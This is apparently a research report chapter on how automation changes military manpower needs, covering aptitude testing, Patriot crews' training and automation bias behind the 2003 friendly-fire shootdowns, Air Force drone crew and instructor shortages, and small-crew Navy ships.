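None of the AFQT's four subtests requires watching a display for a long time or handling several tasks at once. The score may therefore predict who learns a job quickly but miss some of what makes a good supervisor of machines. Graham found a hint of this among the tank trainees, whose scores on tests of spatial ability and hand-eye coordination predicted their gunnery better than general mental ability did.

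Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) were concerned that current entrance tests might not measure what highly automated jobs require. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, an Air Force Research Laboratory study, they first reviewed the literature to identify what such jobs involve, mainly monitoring, multitasking and working with the machine as a teammate. They then pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to see which traits went with good performance. The mental abilities they considered were working memory (holding information in mind while using it), spatial ability, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and control of attention. They also considered personality, proneness to boredom, experience with video games, and a belief that automation ought to be perfect.

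Mental abilities such as working memory proved important. The results for personality varied, suggesting that a trait could help in one setting and not in another. Brady and colleagues recommend that the services try selecting operators with tests of monitoring and multitasking. They also want to know why a trait predicts performance, because the reason affects whether the trait will still matter after the next upgrade. If a trait helps only because it keeps people calm while they multitask, it will matter less once the system removes the need to multitask.

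This evidence concerns which people do better in automated jobs. It does not establish the minimum ability those jobs require, or whether that minimum is higher than it was for manual work. The list of what the tests miss is more specific for cyber jobs. *Enhanced Airman Alignment* (Carretta, Rizer and Brady, 2021) reports that Air Force researchers identified nine aptitudes and traits that are important in these jobs but that existing military tests did not measure adequately, including deductive reasoning, decision-making, situational awareness, and systems thinking, which means understanding how the parts of a system affect each other. The Air Force has begun developing a computer game, in which the player manages a virus epidemic, to measure six of the nine. Nobody has shown that the same nine matter for Patriot operators, but several closely resemble what Bainbridge thought a plant operator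 needed when the automatic controls failed.

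## Patriot crews after 1991: more automation, less experienced operators

Patriot has been the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles since the early 1980s. As its software took over more of the work, its crews changed from operators into supervisors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the Army provided less expertise even though the new job required more. His evidence concerns training and experience, and he does not claim that the Army recruited people with too little aptitude.

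### What the crew does in each mode

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the three jobs in the van from which a Patriot battery fights. The tactical control officer runs the crew and protects friendly aircraft in its sector. This officer is usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer (a technical specialist, normally a former sergeant). The tactical control assistant readies the launchers and presses the switch that fires a missile. A third soldier handles communications. At battalion level, a tactical director coordinates several of these vans.

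The computer follows each object on the radar as a "track" and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, no missile leaves the launcher until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes are levels five and six on Sheridan's scale of automation.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's logic even though Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The resulting mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence what the computer was doing. When the Army first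 fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

### Success in 1991 and the cuts that followed

The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army considered this a triumph, although outside scientists soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down.

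After the war, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. According to Hawley's 2007 review, Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, without success. The Army then reduced its crews' training and their experience, which had mattered in RAND's simulated battles. Hawley does not say how large the cuts were.

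The cuts were consistent with the Patriot developers' assumption that automation would remove many of the human errors seen in older air defence systems and reduce the need for training.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether the computer was right, and they shot the jet down.

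The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake. Hawley's 2017 account gives these steps:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired.
2. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
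3. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
5. As it neared the expected target, the Patriot missile began searching with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was nearby, and the missile destroyed it.

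Hawley's 2007 review says instead that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, the track did not correspond to any aircraft, so the crew had none to recognise.

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. That is an error rate of 18%, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also excludes the friendly aircraft that crews tracked but did not fire on.

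An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This added a human check, but there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in practice the rule took Patriot out of the war.

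### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

The team traced the problem to Patriot's design. The developers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, much as Bainbridge had described. Nobody had paid much attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them, and nobody had established how reliable the computer and the crew would be together.

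The Army also knew from a series of tests that the computer misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach operator training or the units' procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. A crew with ten seconds to question a classification therefore had little reason to think it might be wrong.

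Training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery's van and at battalion level. Hawley's team concluded that all this had made the crews prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

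This persuasively explains why the crews were likely to go along with the computer. It is weaker evidence that a veteran crew would have overruled the computer in ten seconds, since no veteran crew faced the same tracks. Hawley also came to the inquiry with a theory, although he had written it in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

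### Drill and expertise

Drill works well for learning to set up a launcher, because the steps always come in the same order. In an air battle, the next step depends on what has just appeared on the screen, and several responses may be acceptable. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still not know how to fight the battle.

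Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, draw on research into how experts decide under time pressure. Experts recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what they did about it, and quickly imagine whether it would work this time, rather than listing the options and scoring them. This depends on having seen many cases, so someone who has practised only routine battles may see nothing odd about a false track.

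The paper therefore distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when things are as they appear, from adaptive expertise, which is needed when they are not. The entry-level certificate for Patriot crews tested only routine expertise. Experts the team interviewed often called the certificate a "learners permit".

Hawley and colleagues compared the time it took to qualify for three similar jobs:

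| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | about 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | at least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American figures are estimates from people who knew the system. They assume four months of on-the-job training, the shortest period. The assistant's course lasted 19 weeks, with more than half of it spent on maintenance. Israeli trainees spent all their operator training on air battles. The best sergeants became officer candidates, and after their officer courses they spent another year in a unit before they could qualify for live alerts.

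The team also cites an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. That estimate comes from general research on expertise, not from Patriot crews. The comparison does show that two organisations with similar work thought it needed more than three times as much preparation. It has no data on errors, so it does not show that Israeli crews made fewer of them.

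Longer courses alone would not have been enough, because the Army kept moving people. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes Patriot units as very turbulent. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of the turnover, but a considerable part came from the normal workings of the personnel system, which made it hard to keep operators in one position long enough to become competent.

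Army aviation avoids this problem by training many of its pilots as warrant officers, who keep flying throughout their careers while commissioned officers move on to staff jobs and command. Hawley and colleagues wanted something similar for Patriot. It would make crews more experienced without requiring more recruits, though soldiers who stay at the console are not available for other jobs.

### A software test and twenty years of reviews

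The Army wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns and tested it in 2006. During the months of preparation, Hawley's team saw that the test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. In the test, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, under conditions similar to those of 2003. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

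The result is hard to interpret because, as Hawley points out, if test crews are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether bad results come from the system or from the crews. The testers also rewrote some events to work around what the crews could not do. Still, by 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing had reached the same conclusion about the training standard in Patriot's most recent test.

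The 2006 test led an Army official to ask how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed these problems. Hawley went back through the old assessments and found that most dealt with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. This approach was reasonable for the original Patriot, which was only a step beyond the older Hawk missile system. The reviewers kept using it as the crew's job turned into supervision, but operators who did not understand a new function could not report what they were missing.

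Some of the problems had begun to appear in earlier test results. The usual response was to call them isolated training issues that the schools or units could fix later, but most were never fixed.

Army rules made this outcome likely. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it before the Army would release the system, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. But the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training, so nobody had to solve a problem once reviewers had classified it as a training problem.

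MANPRINT's structure also contributed. Separate specialists covered its domains, and no mechanism brought their findings together. Because the design was more automated, operators needed different training and more time in the job, but no single specialist was responsible for noticing that.

### Expertise or design?

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Operators who cannot tell when the computer is wrong leave the decision to it. Pentagon policy required human control over such weapons but had never clearly defined it, and in his experience simply having someone at the console could satisfy the requirement.

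He also wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work. People have difficulty staying alert and are bad at grasping a situation quickly enough to intervene. Simulators are of limited help because it is difficult to rehearse the extreme situations in which intervention matters most.

In 2006 Hawley and colleagues had treated the shortage of expertise as a problem that time and better practice could largely fix. But if no amount of training is enough, the Army could staff every position with veterans and still shoot down its own aircraft. Hawley does not go quite that far, and he still lists a high level of expertise among his conditions for using such systems prudently, along with users who accept that the system can fail and developers who revise the design as they test it. He also favours automatic operation against a mass missile attack, when people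 approving every shot could not keep up.

The crews were arguably not the main problem in 2003. Hawley's own team blamed decisions that designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and stressed that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot operators get more control over engagements and that their training include surprises.

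The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing at a track until an operator explicitly consents. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, this control would probably have prevented it no matter how inexperienced the director was, because readying the launchers would not have fired a missile. It would have been less likely to save the Tornado if the crew believed the classification and consented. The control also did not reduce the need for training. Hawley's team was somewhat surprised to find that each design change altered how crews used the system and gave them more to learn.

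### Attempts to train better judgement

After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators how to check the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and crews still made the same kinds of errors in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School also tried a different teaching method, deliberate practice. Expert instructors led soldiers from a working Patriot unit through repeated exercises on particular skills, with close supervision and feedback. The team reported positive results. Units could later get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

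Graves and colleagues found that training was still mostly procedural a decade later. In the certification exercises they watched, a situation that required a real decision came up only once or twice a day. Sergeants normally fill the assistant's seat, but the researchers saw lower-ranking soldiers there, in one case a private.

Researchers put many such decisions into a computer course lasting about two hours and tested it on 20 soldiers, 11 of whom had been in their current assignment for six months or less. Participants averaged 76% on the beginner module, 64% on the intermediate one, and roughly 40% to 55% on the three advanced ones. Scores measured agreement with a panel of experts, who did not always agree with one another. After the course, the soldiers rated their own skills significantly higher in six of 11 areas. Their average rating for setting priorities among tasks, for example,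 rose from 3.9 to 4.9 on a scale of 0 to 7.

This is weak evidence that the course worked. There was no comparison group, and nobody tested whether the soldiers made better decisions in an air battle afterwards. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants often hold the officer's seat. The low scores on the advanced modules are more informative because they suggest that certified operators often judged difficult situations differently from experts.

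Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers. Operators averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, and trainers averaged 13. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, placing an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias second from last. Most said that the Army had warned them about automation bias so often that they would not simply go along with the computer.

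That could mean the post-2003 training succeeded. But the warrant officers, who generally knew the system best, were more worried about automation bias than the others. They thought operators could still rely on the system too much in less obvious ways, for example by memorising procedures without knowing what the procedures did. The groups were too small to test the difference statistically. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and measuring supervisory skills directly, but did not test them.

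### Crews in 2025 and 2026

Patriot units have since become busier. In Defense News' *Ukraine, Mideast conflicts place renewed pressure on Patriot units* (2023), a senior general says Army air defenders were spending more time deployed than at home. By 2026 Iran was striking US bases in the Middle East, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports a sharp rise in demand and casualties.

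Deployment has mixed effects on expertise. The soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had learned much of what they knew about the system while deployed, when they had time and access to it. But Modern War Institute's *Army Air Defense Has a Problem, and It's More Than Magazine Depth* warns that constant operations are wearing out crews and reducing their opportunities to train, because they no longer get the periods of recovery and training that used to separate deployments. It adds that the National Guard and Army Reserve have no Patriot units to call on.

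The shortage seems to start with recruitment. Defense News reported high retention among air defenders in 2023, and the head of the Army's Human Resources Command said in a Task & Purpose article on air defence that recruiting soldiers was harder than keeping them. High retention helps, but soldiers who stay in the Army don't necessarily keep working at a Patriot console.

Expansion will stretch experienced operators further. The Army plans four more Patriot battalions, according to TWZ's *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. If crews grow in proportion, one post in five will be new, and the Army will have to fill those posts with novices or with veterans from existing crews.

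Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Army also planned to merge the fire-control and launcher specialties into one from 1 October 2026, and was seeking 300 more soldiers beforehand. The merged specialty would cover both Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range missile defence system. This makes soldiers easier to assign, but it may leave each of them with less practice at air battles unless the Army also lengthens their training or keeps them in one job for longer.

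New equipment could reduce the number of units needed. In the U.S. Army's *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions*, General James Mingus says that a new radar and the Integrated Battle Command System, which links radars and launchers in a network, would make 15 battalions worth about 30. Part of the gain comes from splitting batteries up and spreading them out. The new equipment would cover about twice as much without doubling the number of people who know how to supervise it. Hawley and Mares expected in 2007 that integrated air defence would make the operators' job even more demanding.

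## Predator and Reaper crews: a training system that could not fill the posts

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are US Air Force drones that watch an area for hours at a time and can fire missiles. Each has a crew of two on the ground: a pilot, usually an officer, and a sensor operator, an enlisted airman who runs the cameras and other sensors. For years the Air Force could not fill these posts, a more basic problem than the inexperience of Patriot's crews. It was especially short of instructors to train new crews.

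### Why an unmanned aircraft needs so many people

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the shortage in a series of reports. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) explains the demand for people. Commanders ask for combat air patrols, each of which keeps aircraft over an area almost continuously. One patrol takes about four aircraft, three overseas and one at home for training. A small team overseas handles take-off and landing, and crews in the United States work in shifts to fly the rest of the mission over electronic links.

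In 2008 the Air Force set its requirement at ten pilots per patrol. Divided evenly, the 8,760 hours in a year would come to 876 flying hours per pilot. This is close to the Air Force's estimate, reported in GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), that drone pilots averaged 900 hours a year. Fighter pilots averaged 200 hours, mostly in training, and pilots of cargo and tanker aircraft averaged 500.

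Ten pilots per patrol was probably too few, because the study behind the figure left out launching and recovering the aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and some administrative tasks. Squadrons usually had even fewer, between 7 and 8.5, and at times only six. With seven, each pilot's share rises to about 1,250 hours. The Air Force tried to refuse some requests for patrols on these grounds, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overruled some of the refusals. In March 2016 the Air Force had still not updated its requirements, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2016).

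Flying the aircraft remotely made continuous surveillance practical. Commanders wanted a great deal of it, so the need for pilots did not fall. The Air Force flew 12 patrols in fiscal 2006 and 60 in 2015.

### Posts and people, 2013 to 2019

Required posts are those needed for the mission, and authorised posts are those Congress has funded. The table's first row comes from GAO's 2014 report, and the other rows come from GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). The first row also includes pilots of the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, so it is not directly comparable with the rest.

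| Date | Crew members | Posts | People in post | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | All drone pilots | 1,600 required | 1,366 | 85% |
| August 2015 | Predator and Reaper pilots | 1,168 authorised | 908 | 78% |
| September 2019 | Predator and Reaper pilots | 1,652 authorised | 1,320 | 80% |
| September 2019 | Predator and Reaper sensor operators | 1,277 authorised | 919 | 72% |

For all drone pilots, the share of posts filled fell to 83% in March 2015, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), and recovered to 90% a year later. But the share of authorised sensor operator posts that were empty rose from less than 10% in fiscal 2016 to 28% in September 2019.

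Between August 2015 and September 2019 the Air Force added 412 pilots to the Predator and Reaper force, enough to fill every post authorised in 2015 with 152 people to spare. But the number of authorised posts grew by 484 over the same period, so the percentage of posts filled hardly moved. Required posts for all drone pilots reached 2,404 in fiscal 2018, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019). Some of the growth came about because the Air Force had promised units regular time away from combat to rest and train, and it needed more people to keep the patrols going meanwhile.

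Many of the early drone pilots were also on temporary assignment from conventional aircraft, and they took their experience with them when they went back. In March 2016, such pilots filled 37% of drone pilot posts. The Air Force had created a separate career in 2010 for officers who fly only drones. These officers made up 18% of its drone pilots in December 2013 and 64% six years later.

### Bonuses, re-enlistment and private employers

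In fiscal 2013 the Air Force recruited 110 of these drone-only pilots against a goal of 179. Officials blamed potential recruits' poor understanding of the job, and some also described a stigma attached to flying from the ground. Recruiting then improved, and from fiscal 2015 to 2019 the intake averaged 95% of the target for pilots and 88% for sensor operators.

Retention was harder to judge. Pilots who agreed to stay longer could receive up to $35,000 a year, and about 60% of those eligible accepted in fiscal 2018 and 2019. The Air Force normally aims for 60% to 65%, but officials told GAO that this target suited established careers and would leave a growing one short of pilots. Acceptance among pilots with a background in conventional aircraft rose from 55% in fiscal 2016 to 75% in 2019. Among drone-only pilots, on whom the Air Force increasingly depended, it peaked at 63% in 2017 and fell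 to 53% in 2019. Some pilots stay without taking the bonus because they want to remain free to leave, so retention may have been higher than these acceptance rates.

Sensor operators had better offers elsewhere. An Air Force document says that contractors were recruiting experienced ones at more than $100,000 a year, and a senior leader at one base put contractors' pay at two to four times what the Air Force paid. The Air Force introduced extra duty pay for them in November 2017 and re-enlistment bonuses from October 2018. Re-enlistment rose over the same period:

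| Sensor operators who re-enlisted | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019, to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| Second term | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Later terms | 83% | 84% | 85% |

In fiscal 2017, 114 of 191 eligible operators (60%) re-enlisted, and in 2018, 174 of 241 (72%) did. The timing suggests that the money helped, especially with people early in their careers. But there was no comparison group, and senior sensor operators told GAO that the payments were too small to affect their decisions. The increase also did not close the staffing gap, and by September 2019 more than a quarter of the posts were empty.

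### The instructor bottleneck

Most active-duty crews learn to fly the Reaper at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. In March 2015 its training squadrons had 63% of their planned staff. The Air Force had earlier taken instructors away to fly missions, which kept patrols in the air but left fewer people to train new crews. In December 2014 the general in charge of Air Combat Command wrote that "pilot production has been decimated".

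Senior leaders then made instructors a priority, and by March 2017 they had filled 93% of the pilot instructor posts. But in September 2019 Holloman had only 110 pilot instructors for 147 posts (75%) and 82 sensor instructors for 141 (58%).

These percentages understate the shortage, because the Air Force had calculated the number of posts for a 2009 course with 49 training days, and by July 2019 the course had 83. If an instructor can teach a fixed number of days a year, the same staff can train only 59% as many people (49 ÷ 83), and keeping up the original output would take about 249 pilot instructors instead of 147. The 110 in post were 44% of that number. The same calculation gives 34% for sensor instructors.

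The Air Force estimated in its own documents that active-duty instructors could provide only 47% of the required teaching even if every post were filled, less than the 59% calculated above. That calculation accounts for only the length of the course, so something else, perhaps a larger number of students, must explain the difference. About two-thirds of the posts were filled, which would reduce 47% to about 31%. In practice, active-duty instructors provided 27% of the teaching, contractors provided 53%, and nobody provided the remaining 20%.

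The instructors' inexperience may explain part of the shortfall. Of 25 due to arrive for the 2019–20 training session, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in a squadron, so they filled posts while still learning to teach.

The instructor shortage was hard to fix because instructors come from the same squadrons that are short of crews. Sending a good pilot to Holloman to teach leaves a squadron with fewer people for its patrols, but keeping the pilot means fewer new crews arrive later. A training official told GAO that the shortage also increased the remaining instructors' workload and lowered their morale, which might lead some of them to leave.

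In June 2019 the Air Force responded by suspending about 15% of the training until the end of October 2020. By the same arithmetic, this let each instructor train about 18% more people. But the new crews had missed part of the course, and their squadrons were poorly placed to teach them the rest. GAO examined the fiscal 2014 records of seven units and found that, on average, only 35% of pilots had completed the year's further training for all seven of their missions. At least 91% had completed it for surveillance, which they practised every day during long hours on patrol, but only 26% had for air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces before they can be used.

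### What abilities the crews need

The Air Force at first retrained experienced pilots to fly drones without asking what the new job required. That became too expensive, and in 2009 it set up a course for people who had never flown. *Personnel Selection Influences on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Human-System Integration* (Carretta and King, 2015) reports that the Air Force based the entry requirements on those for conventional pilots and made the aptitude standards identical. Those standards are demanding, and Air Force pilot trainees in one large sample had an average IQ of 120, compared with 100 in the general population. The main selection tests predicted success in drone training about as well as in conventional training.

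This does not suggest that flying a drone takes more ability than flying from a cockpit. The first stage of training also cost much less, at about $65,000 per drone pilot compared with an average of $557,000 for a conventional pilot.

The mix of abilities may differ, however. *Selection of UAS Personnel (SUPer) Phase I Report* (Williams, Carretta and colleagues, 2014) brought together earlier studies of drone operators' work, and five experts rated 115 skills and traits from 1 to 5. Putting tasks in order of importance scored 4.8, understanding spoken English 4.6, and vigilance, or staying alert for long periods, 4.4. Existing military tests covered 57 of the 78 items the experts considered at least moderately important. Vigilance was among the gaps because the tests measured it as a personality trait but not as a mental ability. Brady and colleagues had similar concerns about monitoring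 and multitasking in automated jobs generally.

The experts also rated situation awareness highly, but Williams and colleagues removed it from the list. It is hard to measure, and people usually develop it through training and experience, so an entrance test could not select for it. The ratings are only expert opinion, and Carretta points out that personality traits such as conscientiousness rank high on these lists but predict results less well than mental ability. This may be because the usual measures of success don't capture effort or leadership.

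### The Army's enlisted operators

The Army's Gray Eagle is a close relative of the Predator, but its operators are enlisted soldiers who are supervised by officers and have no training in conventional aircraft. The aircraft takes off and lands automatically, which removes much of the work that most resembles ordinary flying. In 2015, Carretta still listed take-off and landing among the manual tasks that automation might one day take over on the Air Force's drones.

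Air Force officials preferred officers as drone pilots because drones fly in complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles. But when GAO reported in 2014, the officials had never formally evaluated whether enlisted or civilian pilots would do the job worse. The Air Force later let enlisted personnel fly the Global Hawk.

The Army had more drone operators than authorised positions in every fiscal year from 2012 to 2015. Their initial training took 20 to 33 weeks, depending on the aircraft, and covered both flying and sensors. Air Force pilots who flew only drones trained for about nine months and learned only the pilot's role. The Army's approach evidently widened the pool of candidates and shortened the training, although the course was still substantial.

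But many of the Army's operators were badly out of practice. An Army review of units flying the Shadow, a smaller drone, found that 61 of the 65 units at home in fiscal 2014 were in the bottom two training categories. These 61 had flown an average of 150 training hours that year and needed 340 to reach the next category. In GAO's focus groups, operators said they spent much of their time mowing lawns, cleaning and standing guard. One had flown 36 training hours in three years, although the minimum was 24 a year. Most groups said their non-aviation commanders did not understand what training drone crews needed.

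The Army's readiness reports did not show this because they combined the drone units' training with that of the larger units they belonged to. Officials had listed units as available to deploy, then discovered that many of the units' pilots had not finished training. The Army had also expanded its drone units so fast that few operators had enough experience to teach, and it waived at least one entry requirement for 73 of the 186 people who took the instructor course between October 2012 and February 2015.

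The accident record is cause for concern, but it does not settle whether officers fly drones more safely. In 2015 the Army found that its drones had a higher mishap rate than its other aircraft, and officials said that poor training had contributed. The relevant comparison, though, is with Air Force drones on similar missions. Most Army operators flew the Shadow, so the training figures are of little use for judging the Gray Eagle. And 11 of the 13 deployed Shadow units had enough flying hours for the top category, so enlisted crews could get enough practice when the Army let them fly. The Army's experience is good evidence that different entry rules and more automation can fill posts, but much weaker evidence that the resulting crews were as capable.

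### Workload, status and shift work

GAO's reports contain little sign that the Air Force ran out of people able to do the work. It came close to its recruiting targets for pilots after 2015, even with a high aptitude standard. Screening during basic training disqualified about 11% of recruits for the sensor operator's job, but it tested for behavioural and mental health problems. A lower aptitude standard would have widened the pool, as in the Army, but would not have produced more instructors in the short run.

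Low status probably made recruiting harder in the early years. Most cadets wanted to fly conventional aircraft, and drone pilots had lower promotion rates than other pilots. GAO found that promotion rates were generally similar from 2013, but the shortage continued. Drone pilots still had fewer of the non-operational staff positions that help officers advance, with 83 in fiscal 2018 compared with 330 for fighter pilots.

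Workload is a better explanation for the later years. In January 2015 the Secretary of the Air Force said that drone pilots flew an average of six days in a row and worked 13 to 14 hours a day. Leaders at one base told GAO that people moved to the Air National Guard or left the service altogether to get a break from combat. The shortage increased the workload of those who stayed, which gave them another reason to leave.

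The shifts made this worse. Crews typically changed shifts every five to eight weeks, although health specialists at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada cited research suggesting that staying on one shift for three to four months would let the body adjust better. In 12 of the 14 focus groups GAO held for its 2020 report, participants said it was difficult to get enough sleep. Participants in 12 of the groups also valued contributing to operations every day. The groups included only 105 people at three bases and may not represent the whole force.

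### Enough crews by 2024, and one pilot for several aircraft

The Air Force's shortage eventually ended. By June 2024, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), it had introduced the promised periods away from combat. Officials said it had enough people because of "reduced requirements and high retention". The notes do not separate the two effects, but lower demand was clearly part of the reason. The Air Force also recalculated how many instructor posts it needed in December 2023. Documents from January 2025 show that it now updates the number every year to reflect planned student numbers, and adjusts it when the course changes.

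Automation could further reduce the number of pilots needed if one person supervised several aircraft. With one pilot for every two aircraft, the old requirement of ten pilots per patrol would nominally fall to five. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because a pilot preparing a missile strike could not also watch a second aircraft properly, and somebody else would have to be ready to take it over.

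Carretta thought in 2015 that such an arrangement might become possible, perhaps even with swarms of drones, and expected it to give the operator a high mental workload. Hand-eye coordination would matter less and complex reasoning more. This was a forecast, with no test of how well people would manage. If the forecast is right, the Air Force will need fewer pilots but will have to select them more strictly for reasoning ability.

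## Small-crew Navy ships: fewer sailors who each had to know more

In the 2000s the US Navy tried to run ships with far fewer people. Its main example was the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small warship for shallow coastal waters. The Navy planned to sail it with a core crew of 40, compared with about 170 on a frigate and about 250 on a destroyer. Each sailor in the smaller crew needed more training and experience.

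### The case for smaller crews

The Navy wanted smaller crews mainly to save money. A ship's crew is the largest single expense over its life, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), which reviewed attempts to reduce crews on four planned ships. The aim was to use people only where they were worth the money, and to decide where that was through human-systems integration while the ship was still in development.

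On the LCS, the Navy wanted the 40 core sailors to spend nearly all their time operating the ship, so it moved other work elsewhere. Automation would do some of it, contractors would do most of the preventive maintenance in port, and staff ashore would handle supply and pay records. A separate team of 15 to 20 would operate the equipment for the ship's current mission, which could be fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. Another 23 people would look after the aircraft.

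The figure of 40 had a weak basis. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010) found that it came from a 2005 conference on ways to shrink the crew. The Navy normally sets crew sizes by analysing the workload, but it did not expect to finish that analysis until about fiscal 2014, and it planned to have bought 19 ships by then.

### What each sailor had to know

On most ships, new sailors finish learning their jobs on board, which takes about six months of supervised work. The LCS crew was too small to supervise learners, so the Navy required sailors to arrive fully qualified. They also had to train outside their specialty. An electronics technician, for example, trained in the work of a fire controlman, who looks after weapon systems. Sailors also had side jobs, such as cutting hair or running the ship's store.

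GAO compared a sample of LCS posts with similar posts on other ships and found that LCS sailors needed an average of 484 days of training before joining their crew, against 103 days for destroyer sailors. GAO had picked posts that required varied training or looked hard to fill, so the average for the whole crew was probably lower. The comparison also leaves out the six months of learning on board. Including them raises the destroyer figure to roughly 280 days, and the LCS figure is still about 70% higher.

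The Navy also wanted experienced people, and each post required an exact pay grade. Personnel officials had to choose sailors 18 to 24 months ahead, compared with 5 to 9 months for other ships. Their computer system handled only the next 12 months, so they made these selections by hand. On average, a sailor trained for about 16 months, then served 36 months with an LCS crew but was deployed for only 8 to 12 of them.

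This way of choosing people was unusual for the Navy. CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges* reports that the Navy records sailors' skills but generally treats people of the same occupation and rank as interchangeable, because vacancies and competing priorities make closer matching difficult.

GAO's list of entry requirements includes seniority, physical fitness and colour vision, but no higher aptitude score. The LCS is therefore good evidence that a smaller crew can need more training and experience, but weaker evidence that it needs higher aptitude. Abler sailors would presumably still learn a second trade faster.

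### USS Freedom in Singapore

In 2013 the Navy sent the first LCS, USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months to test the concept. Internal reviews had already warned of overwork, so the Navy added ten sailors to the core crew and soon made 50 the standard. Going beyond 50 would have required significant changes to the ship's design.

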